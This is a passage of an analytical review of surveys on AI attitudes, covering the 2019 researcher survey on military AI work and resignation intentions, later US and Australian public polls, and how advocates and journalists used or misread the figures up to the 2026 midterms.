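On average, researchers slightly favoured research on military logistics, such as moving supplies, slightly opposed surveillance tools, and clearly opposed weapons that could kill without a human decision. The order was generally the same for researchers in academia and industry, and for those who had studied in different parts of the world. Aiken, Kagan and Page found a similar pattern in a 2020 survey of US-based AI professionals, who objected more to battlefield uses than to other military applications.

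Researchers expressed low trust in armed forces elsewhere in the questionnaire, but the average respondent still mildly supported work on military supply chains. Distrust may have mattered more for applications that gave the military greater power to do harm.

Respondents also gave their opinion of Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon computer vision project. Thirty-eight percent strongly supported the decision, 21 percent supported it less strongly and 9 percent opposed it. About a third took neither side or had no opinion.

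A clear majority supported leaving Maven, but a smaller one than opposed work on autonomous weapons. Maven was harder to classify. It used software to analyse images, and Google's employees objected because the military might use the results for targeting. A researcher could see it as surveillance, a step towards weapons or a way to help analysts make fewer mistakes. Most real contracts are similarly ambiguous, so views on Maven may be a better guide to how researchers would react to them than views on an obvious weapon.

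### How 42 percent becomes 31 percent

Respondents who opposed research on an application could then choose several actions they would take if their own organisation decided to work on it. Most opponents of each application said they would avoid the project, raise their concerns with a superior or sign a petition.

The best-known answer concerns resignation. Of those who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign. Zhang and colleagues also report that 31 percent of researchers would do so. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators. Of the 306 people who gave their views on these weapons, 225 were opposed and received the follow-up question. The share of everyone asked about the weapons is therefore:

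0.42 × 225 / 306 = 0.31

That is about 95 people. The table shows the same conversion for two other actions. The figures for avoiding the project among all respondents and for speaking out among opponents are calculated from the published percentages.

| Action over autonomous weapons | Share of the 225 opponents | Share of all 306 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% |
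| Speak out to the media or online | 34% | 25% |

The 31 percent figure is based on the assumption that none of the other 81 people would resign. This is reasonable, since few people would leave a job over research they didn't oppose, but Zhang and colleagues never asked them whether they would. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the result is consistent with a share between about a quarter and just over a third of researchers.

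More important, the answer combines two actions with very different consequences. Threatening to resign may take one email, and the person can stay if the employer doesn't give in. Resigning can mean losing an income and, for people working abroad, the right to stay in the country. All 95 respondents who chose this answer might have meant only that they would threaten to resign. Separate options for "threaten to resign" and "resign if the project went ahead" would have given employers and campaigners a much more useful number.

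### From intentions to conduct

The situation was also unrealistic for many respondents. Four in five worked in academia, where few departments are likely to announce a programme to build autonomous weapons, so a professor can promise to resign over such an announcement knowing that it will probably never happen. Employees of a company with defence customers face a more realistic choice, but it is usually less clear-cut, because a general-purpose system or an image classifier may have both harmless and lethal uses.

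In the survey, 42 percent of opponents of autonomous weapons said they would resign or threaten to. Project Maven is the closest thing to a test of such intentions. About 3,000 Google employees signed the petition, but Gizmodo reported in May 2018 that only about a dozen had resigned.

The comparison is rough because Google's signatories had many kinds of job, while the survey covered researchers who had published papers. Maven was also not a contract to build fully autonomous weapons, and Google gave way before most objectors had to decide whether to leave. Some may have privately threatened to resign. But the case suggests that the survey's figures for easy actions, such as signing a petition, are a better guide to behaviour than its figure for resignation.

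The Google case also shows that few people need to resign for a protest to work. Google was competing for staff who could easily find other jobs, and a public dispute threatened its reputation. If even a small part of the 31 percent had carried out their threat, an AI laboratory could have lost people it would struggle to replace. The effect on an employer would depend on who left, but the survey's totals count a first-year doctoral student and the head of a research team equally.

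Google's AI principles of June 2018 ruled out designing AI for weapons, but the company removed that commitment in February 2025. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to develop AI for national security.

Leading AI companies took on defence work despite researchers' opposition, but these decisions don't show that the researchers surveyed in 2019 were insincere. The contracts covered many kinds of task, and some may have been closer to the logistics work that respondents mildly supported than to the weapons they opposed. Executives made the decisions, and by 2025 the companies employed thousands of people who had not published at a 2018 conference. People who objected strongly may also have avoided working at these companies, leaving staff who were more comfortable with defence work.

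Part of the field moved towards the publication practices respondents had said they wanted. In 2020 NeurIPS first required authors to submit statements about the impact of their research, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them. The ethics review went further than the survey's definition of pre-publication review, because the conference could refuse a paper. However, the organisers made these changes, and nobody has shown that the opinions of ordinary authors influenced them.

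Companies became less open about their research. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the details of its training method, citing both competition and safety. The report arguably provided the high-level description of methods that 84 percent of respondents wanted every time, but it fell well short of the detailed description that most thought researchers should almost always provide.

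O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI research was rapidly being privatised when they ran their survey in 2024. As more research moves into companies, researchers' views on what the field should publish matter less, because their employers increasingly make that decision.

Zhang and colleagues could still test how well the answers predicted behaviour. They gathered respondents' workplaces from public sources, so they could identify those whose employers later took on military work and count how many who had promised to resign had left. The number might be small, and people also leave jobs for other reasons. But comparing their departure rate with that of colleagues who had not made that promise would show whether the answer predicted leaving, and the team could publish the totals without naming anyone.

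## How later polls repeated or changed the questions

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2018 but have rarely reused Zhang and Dafoe's questions. Some of the best-known polls on AI risk borrowed their wording from other polls, and many newer ones ask about particular laws. Two Australian teams borrowed much more from the 2018 survey.

### Rethink Priorities and worry about AI

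Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, surveyed American adults in April 2023 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. It analysed 2,444 responses with multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates how each kind of person would answer, then weights each estimate by how many such people live in the country.

Rethink Priorities wrote that its poll replicated and extended a recent YouGov poll and also drew on polls by Monmouth University and by Harris and MITRE. It did not list the 2018 survey among its sources. The results show how much answers can vary between polls on the same subject.

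| Subject | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing some AI research | YouGov: 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| A federal agency to regulate AI, like the Food and Drug Administration | Monmouth: 55% in favour, 41% against | 70% in favour, 21% against |
| Whether AI will do more good or harm | Monmouth: 9% more good, 41% more harm, 46% equal | 48% more good, 31% more harm, 19% equal |
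| Chance that AI will cause human extinction | YouGov, no time limit: 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |

Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain why it found less support for a pause than YouGov did. One YouGov version told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, while Rethink Priorities wrote "some" and added an opposing view. But another YouGov version also included an opposing view, and 60 percent still supported the pause.

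The two questions about a federal agency were almost the same, so wording explains even less of the 15-point difference between their results. The samples differed, and the polls were three months apart, with news about AI in between. In its question about good and harm, Monmouth had described AI as computers that "can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between the extremes, so the effects of the description and the scale can't be separated.

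Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and 72 percent said only a little or not at all. In YouGov's poll, 46 percent had been at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, but people can say extinction concerns them when a pollster raises it and rarely think about it otherwise.

Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, reported a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 adults, conducted between February and April 2025. In it, 56 percent worried little or not at all, leaving about 44 percent who worried at least a fair amount, up from 28 percent two years earlier. Nearly all of that rise had happened by summer 2024.

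Elsey and Moss measured the change with the "probability of superiority", the chance that a random person from one survey worries more than a random person from another, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.59 for 2025 compared with April 2023, and 0.51 compared with summer 2024. They interpret the 0.59 as the share of adults who would report more worry than they would have in 2023. But the statistic compares two groups, so it can't show how many individuals became more worried.

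About half of the 2025 sample also rated statements about AI from −3 to 3. A statement of concern about biased algorithms and privacy averaged 1.4, but a version that put these problems ahead of "speculative" harms averaged 1.0. A statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and a call to accelerate AI development averaged −0.3. Because respondents did not, on average, agree with acceleration, a habit of agreeing with any statement is a poor explanation for the concern in this survey.

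The trend in worry starts with Rethink Priorities' own polls of 2023. It can't show whether Americans worry more than they did in 2018.

### The Australian surveys

Selwyn, Gallo Cordoba and colleagues (2020), in *AI for social good?*, surveyed 2,019 Australian adults through an online panel in April 2020. Four of their seven sections include questions adapted from Zhang and Dafoe, covering support for developing AI, the problems it raises, confidence in organisations, and expectations for the future.

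GovTech Review's *Research explores Australian public attitudes towards AI* reported that nearly half of Australians supported high-level machine intelligence, compared with 31 percent of Americans in the earlier survey it used as a baseline. The gap may reflect national differences, the adapted wording, or the two years between the surveys.

For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis surveyed 2,575 Australians in June and July of that year. They say in an endnote that they adapted their descriptions of AI challenges from the 2018 survey. They used 12 of its 13 challenges, leaving out US–China rivalry, and again offered seven ranges of likelihood, from under 5 percent to over 95 percent.

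Australians most often expected fake content, surveillance, data privacy and cyber attacks to affect large numbers of people within ten years. Between 67 and 70 percent considered each likely. Americans had rated the same four most likely in 2018. Two random sets of four from the 12 challenges would match only once in 495 tries on average, so the match is good evidence that the two publics had similar expectations. Both also thought autonomous weapons the least likely to affect many people in their own country.

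The importance ratings are harder to compare because Lockey and colleagues changed the scale. They added "extremely important" above "very important", the highest answer in 2018, and reported the two together. In 2020, between 90 and 97 percent of Australians chose one of these two answers for each challenge, while in 2018 between 53 and 64 percent of Americans had called each challenge "very important". Some of the Australians might have chosen the answer below "very important" on the 2018 scale.

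### From careful management to named policies

The 2018 statement that AI needs careful management named no policy. By 2023 pollsters were asking about a pause and a regulatory agency, and by 2026 they were asking about particular bills in Congress. Agreeing with a named policy commits a person to more than agreeing that AI needs careful management. But most of these proposals are little known, so respondents have to rely on the pollster's description.

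The AI Policy Institute uses its polls to campaign on AI policy. In *New Polling*, for instance, it promoted the finding that 81 percent of voters in toss-up House districts preferred "guardrails" on AI to no regulation.

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives the results for eight questions about federal oversight. The poll's margin of error was 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 points for a simple random sample of the same size. If weighting explains the difference, the sample was about as informative as 540 unweighted respondents.

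| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Support or oppose a formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
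| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The institute attributes the range from 59 to 78 percent to how it framed the question, but the full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the policies also differed. In one version, 59 percent supported tests by government experts, which the question described as something the government was arranging with companies. In another, 71 percent supported a bill requiring companies to test their own models. People may simply have preferred the bill.

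The questions also presented different arguments. All three support-or-oppose questions included a warning that the policy could slow innovation or give the government too much influence. The institute says it generally paired each option with its strongest objection, but the question that produced 78 percent mentioned no drawback of mandatory standards. In that question, the institute told respondents that the standards would help stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. The alternative left users responsible for all illegal activity.

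The institute also says it split the sample to test some framings, but it doesn't say how many people answered each one. If everyone answered all eight questions, the earlier questions may have influenced the later answers. If different people answered different questions, each result has a wider margin of error than 4.2 points.

Its questions about bans show the effect of wording more clearly, because the ban stayed almost the same while the alternative changed.

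| Choice | For the ban | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on new local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on new local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

A campaigner could accurately report that 63 percent of voters chose to ban more powerful AI, and an opponent could accurately report that only 21 percent did. Both figures can be right because many voters probably preferred guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. Giving everyone all three options at once would have shown how many people put each first.

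The institute overstates support for data centres with guardrails. It says 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans "accept" them, but those figures come from a question whose only options were data centres with or without guardrails. When voters could refuse the data centre, 44 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose the version with guardrails. That version also promised job protections such as retraining, so some people may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

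A poll's headline figure also depends on how the pollster combines the answers. Sixteen percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, 50 percent would let them do so until Congress passes a law, and 20 percent would let states set their own rules. The institute combines the last two groups and says 70 percent want states to keep some authority. Combining the first two gives 66 percent who want state regulation to end now or once Congress acts.

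The survey's highest figures come from one-sided statements. Eighty-six percent of voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. As with careful management, few people would object to either proposal in principle, and neither statement included a drawback. The institute acknowledges that it did not specify how an off switch would work.

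Party differences also depend on the question. The institute found that 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. A month earlier, Fox News had asked 1,002 randomly sampled registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about the same share of Republicans chose acting independently.

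### Pew and Annenberg

Pew Research Center and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center recruit respondents at random and have repeated some of their questions, so their polls are better evidence of how opinion is changing than a single survey of volunteers.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reported Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Fifty-seven percent rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. Since 2021, Pew has also asked how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

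| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Concern has since been steady.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Seventeen percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, 42 percent expected a negative one and 32 percent expected both equally. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much.

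This question is more informative than the one about careful management because it lets respondents say they are content with existing rules. Someone with that view could also agree that AI needs careful management. Majorities of both Democrats (77 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) wanted the government to do more.

Annenberg repeated the question in June and July with 1,320 people, 1,241 of whom had taken the first survey. According to its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), the share who said "too little" rose to 68 percent, but chance could explain the difference. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, an increase too large to be due to chance.

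Interviewing the same people twice measures changes in opinion more precisely. Annenberg's 95 percent range for the rise in opposition to data centres was 6.9 to 16.6 points when it compared the two full samples, and 9.0 to 16.1 points when it measured the change in each person's answer.

The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, out of a maximum of 1. Many people therefore have a real opinion about AI that lasts at least four months, though individual answers still change a good deal.

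### The 2025 review and its database

In their 2025 review of research on public attitudes, Dreksler and colleagues used a database that Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab developed with other universities. The database contains 1,872 questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Of the studies, 189 surveyed the public and the rest surveyed groups such as experts.

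The review found few studies that tracked opinion over time. Germany had a monthly survey of about 1,000 people from 2020 to 2024, and the British government had run several repeated surveys, but the review found no comparable American survey. Pew's annual question covers only general concern, so it only partly fills that gap.

Researchers had also made little use of validated measures, which are sets of questions tested for consistency and for whether they measure what they should. Only 35 percent of surveys combined several questions into one score, which reduces the effect of any one question's wording. Only 18 percent of the studies that described their sampling used random samples, and 43 percent recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. Just 11 percent offered a "don't know" answer, and 17 percent of publications provided their raw data.

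By these standards the 2018 survey was better than most, although it relied mainly on single questions and on volunteers.

Dreksler and colleagues recommend that governments and other funders commit now to long-running surveys, and suggest adding AI questions to established ones such as the European Social Survey. They want researchers to use tested measures, share their data and study whether attitudes affect how people vote or use AI. They also advise readers to look at all the answers. For example, in the Office for National Statistics' survey of the British public, the largest group, 43 percent, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal. Readers who compared only the other answers would miss this.

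### Which results have held up

Several of the 2018 findings look sound because later surveys produced similar results. The Centre's own 2023 survey again found overwhelming agreement that AI needs careful management. Concern about data has remained prominent, with 69 percent of Annenberg's summer 2026 respondents expecting AI to harm privacy and data security. Americans were also still pessimistic about jobs, with 58 percent expecting a negative effect on employment and 12 percent a positive one. The 2018 respondents' high confidence in universities and the military recurred in Australia, where Lockey and colleagues found that universities and defence organisations were the most trusted to develop AI.

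In 2018 Americans rated harm from AI as the least likely of 15 global risks over the next ten years. AI still ranked low in 2023, when only 4 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. But Dreksler and colleagues warned in 2025 that the evidence on this was limited and out of date, and predicted that concern would increase.

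Overall opinion of AI has probably become less favourable. In 2018, supporters of developing AI outnumbered opponents by almost two to one. In 2026, people who expected AI to harm the country outnumbered those who expected it to help by more than two to one. Because those two questions differ, Pew's repeated question is stronger evidence of a shift, but Pew first asked it in 2021.

The difference between the parties seems to have reversed. In 2018, Democrats supported developing AI more than otherwise similar Republicans did. In summer 2026, 15 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that AI would have a positive effect. The AI Policy Institute found that 14 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans were more excited than concerned. Donald Trump was president in both years, so a change in the party in power can't explain the reversal.

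The effect of age is now unclear. Older Americans tended to be less supportive of AI in 2018, and the AI Policy Institute later found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. Yet in Annenberg's survey from the same summer as the Institute's, 47 percent of people under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Kennedy and colleagues also found that younger people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on creative thinking.

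The two surveys in which older people were more negative used volunteers, while Pew and Annenberg recruited at random. The results may conflict because of the kind of young person who joins an opt-in panel. Differences in the questions may also explain the conflict, since someone can feel uneasy about AI without expecting it to damage the country.

None of these later American polls properly repeated the 2018 questions on support for developing AI, the 13 governance challenges or trust in named institutions, and none repeated the arms-race experiment. There is therefore no later figure comparable to the 41 percent who supported developing AI. To get one, a pollster would first have to show people the same definition of AI and five of the same 14 examples.

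## How policy arguments have used the findings

Journalists, think tanks and campaigners have used the surveys to argue about what governments and companies should do, but their arguments usually need a premise that the surveys didn't test. In their 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that public opinion would shape "both where AI development and policy should go and where it will go". The "should" depends on the premise that lawmakers ought to give people what they want, and the "will" on the premise that they respond to it, neither of which a poll can establish.

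### The public wants AI regulated

Zhang and Dafoe published their report in January 2019. That month, Hao (2019) covered it for MIT Technology Review in *Americans want to regulate AI but don’t trust anyone to do it*, and the electronics magazine ECN (2019) summarised it. Later, Brookings cited the survey in a policy brief, and AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* included it in a list of polls. AI100, a long-running Stanford University study, also cited it in *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, part of its 2021 report.

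| Source | What it reported | What the survey measured | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao | Americans "overwhelmingly agree that it should be regulated" | 82% agreed that AI and/or robots require careful management | No |
| ECN | 82% believe that AI and robot development "needs stringent supervision" | The same statement | No |
| Brookings | 84% believe that AI should be carefully managed | 84% agreed with the version that named only AI | Yes |
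| AI Impacts | The public is concerned about some AI issues, especially privacy, surveillance and cyber attacks | High ratings for all 13 problems, with these three among the highest | Yes |
| AI100 | Positive attitudes are more common among wealthy, educated and male people and those with experience of technology | Support for developing AI, which was higher in each of these groups | Yes |

Hao also gave the finding accurately further down the article, but readers would have met the headline first.

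AI Impacts reported the ratings correctly but used them to support a conclusion about regulating AI for safety. Someone who worries about surveillance may want a privacy law and have no view on testing powerful models. AI Impacts also lists more direct evidence, a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 71 percent of Americans agreed there should be national regulations on AI.

Support for careful management implies support for regulation only if people want the government to do the managing, and to do it by law. The 2018 survey gave no evidence that they do, but other polls have. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2022 survey in which 71 percent of people worldwide disagreed with the statement that "AI regulation is not needed". This is better evidence than the 82 percent, because people who agree with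 any statement a pollster reads them would have counted against regulation. Hao's claim was therefore probably right about Americans, even though the 2018 survey didn't show it.

General public support for regulation doesn't show legislators which rules to write. Brookings reported that 51 percent of Americans thought tech companies should be regulated more than they were, but the public was evenly split on a proposal to regulate the algorithms that recommend content on social media.

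Dafoe used the survey to make a different argument. He told Hao that there was no consensus in favour of developing advanced AI, and that people might come to see its development as illegitimate or turn against it politically. The survey supports the claim about consensus, since about a third of Americans wanted high-level machine intelligence developed and 27 percent did not. The warning about opposition depends on people without a firm view becoming opponents, when they could equally become supporters.

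### Who should govern AI

The other half of Hao's headline was that Americans don't trust anyone to regulate AI. Hao based this on the finding that no institution had the confidence of more than 50 percent of respondents. That holds only if "don't know" answers count as distrust.

Zhang and Dafoe also never asked who should regulate AI, and their question about managing it left out universities and the military.

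Anyone who argues that a trusted body should govern AI has to assume that the body could do the job. University researchers can't fine a company or inspect its computers. The military ranked near the top of the public's list of trusted bodies, but hardly anyone would conclude that it should write the rules on biased hiring software. Findings about distrust are also hard to use in policy arguments. Brookings noted that Americans trusted tech companies more than the federal government to manage AI, but also that 51 percent wanted those companies regulated more. A lobbyist who quoted only the trust result could make it sound like support for self-regulation.

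In their 2025 commentary, Dreksler and colleagues concluded, much as Hao had, that people want AI regulated but don't trust companies or the government to do it well alone. Their evidence was more suitable than Hao's. In July 2023, 82 percent of American voters agreed that tech executives could not be trusted to regulate their own industry (the careful-management figure is also 82 percent, by coincidence). In another 2023 survey, 63 percent of Americans said regulators didn't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them.

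The findings have been used to argue for involving many kinds of organisation and building up the government's expertise. The case for expertise follows fairly directly from the complaint about the government's competence. The case for wide involvement rests partly on an August 2023 survey in which most Americans wanted companies, government agencies, universities, outside experts and users all to have at least a moderate role in setting ethical standards. Respondents could give every group a role without choosing between them, so the answers don't show who should decide when the groups disagree.

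### Experts want more safety research

People who want more money for safety research can point out that researchers in the field think it has too low a priority. The 68 percent figure from the 2019 researcher survey supports that modest claim. A commenter on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), an online post about AI Impacts' survey of that year, called researchers' support "a requisite step for providing more resources to AI safety researchers".

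A funder deciding whether to move money also needs to know whether more funding would produce useful research. The 2019 survey defined safety research so broadly that the 68 percent figure doesn't show which kind to support.

### Experts see a real chance of extinction

In the 2019 survey, the median researcher put a 2 percent chance on the long-run effect of advanced AI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions this result beside the 5 percent found in both 2016 and 2022, and calls the 2019 question "similar but non-identical". That caution is justified because the 2019 team changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence and reworded many questions.

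In its FAQ, AI Impacts argues that the 5 percent figure is robust because four versions of the question in 2023 all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. The lower figure from 2019 is a reason to be a little less confident that a different questionnaire would produce a similar result.

Campaigners have an incentive to quote higher numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, correctly cites the finding that 48 percent of researchers surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and describes such concerns as widespread in the field. Alongside that figure, AI Impacts reported that another 25 percent of respondents put the chance at zero. Applying either number to the whole field requires assuming that the five-sixths of researchers who didn't answer would have said much the same.

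*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the weaker claim that many AI experts see a "non-negligible chance" of outcomes as bad as extinction. Even the 2019 result would support this, since half the respondents put the chance at 2 percent or more. It would not support the guide's own estimate of around 10 percent within 100 years. The guide's author, Hilton, based that figure on other people's estimates, made by a variety of methods, and acknowledged that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5 percent and others well above 50 percent.

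A median also hides how worried the most worried people are. Suppose five researchers put the chance at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 50 percent. The median is 2 percent, but the average is:

(0 + 1 + 2 + 10 + 50) / 5 = 12.6 percent

People could cite the first number to play down the risk or the second to raise alarm. Katja Grace, quoted by OODA Loop, thinks that researchers' general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" matters more than the exact percentage. This is a sensible way to read such answers, but an advocate of a particular policy would still have to show that the policy would reduce the risk by enough to outweigh its downsides.

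The public's answers about extinction are easy to confuse with the researchers'. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans what overall effect they expected high-level machine intelligence to have on humanity, and 12 percent chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The 12 percent is a share of respondents and the researchers' 2 percent is a probability, so the two numbers don't show that the public thinks extinction is six times as likely as the researchers do.

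ECN made a different mistake with the 12 percent. It reported that 34 percent expected a harmful effect "while 12 percent took it even further", as though these were separate groups, which would make its figures add up to 112 percent. Statista, whose chart ECN reproduced, correctly included the 12 percent in the 34 percent.

Forecasts of when such machines will arrive also lose their original definitions when cited. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, forecast threats to humanity. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the results with three surveys of researchers and lists 2060 as the year by which those surveyed in 2019 saw an even chance of "human-level machine intelligence". Hadshar says this requires machines to outperform people at all tasks,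 but the main 2019 definition required this only for almost all economically relevant tasks.

Hadshar's conclusion that the superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the researchers did depends on the assumption that human-level machine intelligence is harder to achieve than AI that transforms the economy. That assumption is less secure under the easier 2019 definition.

### Researchers will refuse to build weapons

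Brookings argued that mobilising machine learning researchers might do more to restrict lethal autonomous weapons than mobilising the public, because researchers build the key components. It cited a pledge signed by leading researchers, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind, as well as Google's departure from Project Maven after its engineers protested. The 2019 researcher survey seems to strengthen this argument, since 58 percent of respondents strongly opposed work on these weapons and 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to.

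The argument also depends on researchers doing what they said, employers struggling to replace them, and governments being unable to get the work done elsewhere. Brookings itself listed the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and Israel among the countries that opposed a ban, and some of these countries could draw on researchers who have never published at NeurIPS or ICML.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, the Pentagon barred the use of Anthropic's AI model in 2026 because the company would not allow it to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's limits resembled the views of machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019, who on average opposed work on surveillance tools and autonomous weapons, but there is no evidence in this account that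 staff opinion led to those limits.

A company that controls a finished model can withhold it from a customer, which a researcher who resigns can't do. But the Pentagon was able to penalise Anthropic for refusing, and it already had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors. Refusing can therefore harm the people who refuse without stopping the weapon.

Brookings also wrote that explaining the security risks of an arms race can reduce support for military investment. Zhang said in her 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute that messages explaining these risks tended to lower support. Both statements are too broad, because only one of the two warnings in the 2018 experiment had a detectable effect. A campaign that explained the risks might therefore not reduce support.

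### Weak opinions, limited expertise and interested sponsors

One objection to all these uses of the public survey is that people have no settled opinions on a subject they hardly know. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) found that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as human-like. Respondents also reacted to a list of problems that Zhang and Dafoe had written. Kelsey Piper, who had covered the report for Vox, obscured this in a radio interview, *Will AI help humanity?* (Ryssdal, Purser and McHenry, 2019), by saying that job losses were among the concerns "a lot of the public mentioned". Zhang and Dafoe had asked people to rate unemployment, which came second from last in importance but still scored high.

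Advocates can reply that people can have a stake in a technology without understanding it, which is a good reason to consult the public. They can also argue that a weak opinion shows how voters might react if the subject became prominent, but that is a risky prediction. Democrats were more enthusiastic about AI than Republicans in 2018 and are now less so, which shows that early opinions can change direction once politicians and events give people more to base them on.

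Critics of the researcher surveys argue that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an authority on its effects on society. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were "performing a careful risk analysis", and said that funders should pay for research into each risk and benefit instead. Tim van Erven complained that the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. One of the researchers who ran the 2023 survey replied, in Gizmodo, that respondents' familiarity with the technology and its past progress put them in a good position to make "educated guesses".

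Both sides are partly right, because the surveys asked several kinds of question. Researchers know a great deal about what their field neglects, how it publishes and which jobs they would refuse. But any estimate of the chance of extinction depends on war, labour markets and how governments behave in a crisis, and researchers have no special knowledge of these. Their 68 percent figure on safety research therefore deserves more weight than their 2 percent figure on extinction.

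Asking respondents for their reasons might help, but even careful discussion may not produce a number that policymakers can rely on. The 2022 forecasting tournament offered incentives for accuracy and prizes for good written arguments, and had participants work in teams over four months. According to Hadshar, superforecasters and experts still disagreed more about AI than about anything else.

Critics also object that the sponsors had a stake in the answers. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The Centre and several of its funders were also interested in long-term risk. Grace replied that she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction,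 and that opinions within AI Impacts varied more than people thought.

Grace's reply concerns the researchers' honesty, but a sponsor can also influence a survey through its choice of subjects. A survey that asks about extinction produces a number for headlines, even if respondents would never have raised the subject. Grace answers that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take the risk seriously. That is reasonable, as long as readers know that respondents were prompted.

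The results give little sign that the sponsors got the answers they might have wanted. Americans rated critical system failure, the item describing mass death, as the least important of 13 problems, and the researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction was lower in 2019 than in 2016. A sponsor's name could still affect who takes part. In the discussion of the 2022 survey results, one participant wrote that there was no good way to tell whether the logos of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, had biased the sample. That is true once a survey is finished, but a future survey could measure the effect by putting the logos on a random half of its invitations.

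### Did AI move votes or laws?

Agreement in a poll puts little pressure on legislators if voters won't reward or punish them over the issue. The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide some evidence on whether voters will, mostly about data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

AI was not the main issue for voters. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues. A pre-election poll reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

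However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor. Both results can be true because a voter can name several major factors but only one most important issue. An advocate could cite the CBS figure to argue that AI was central to the election, and an opponent could cite the AP figure to argue that it hardly mattered.

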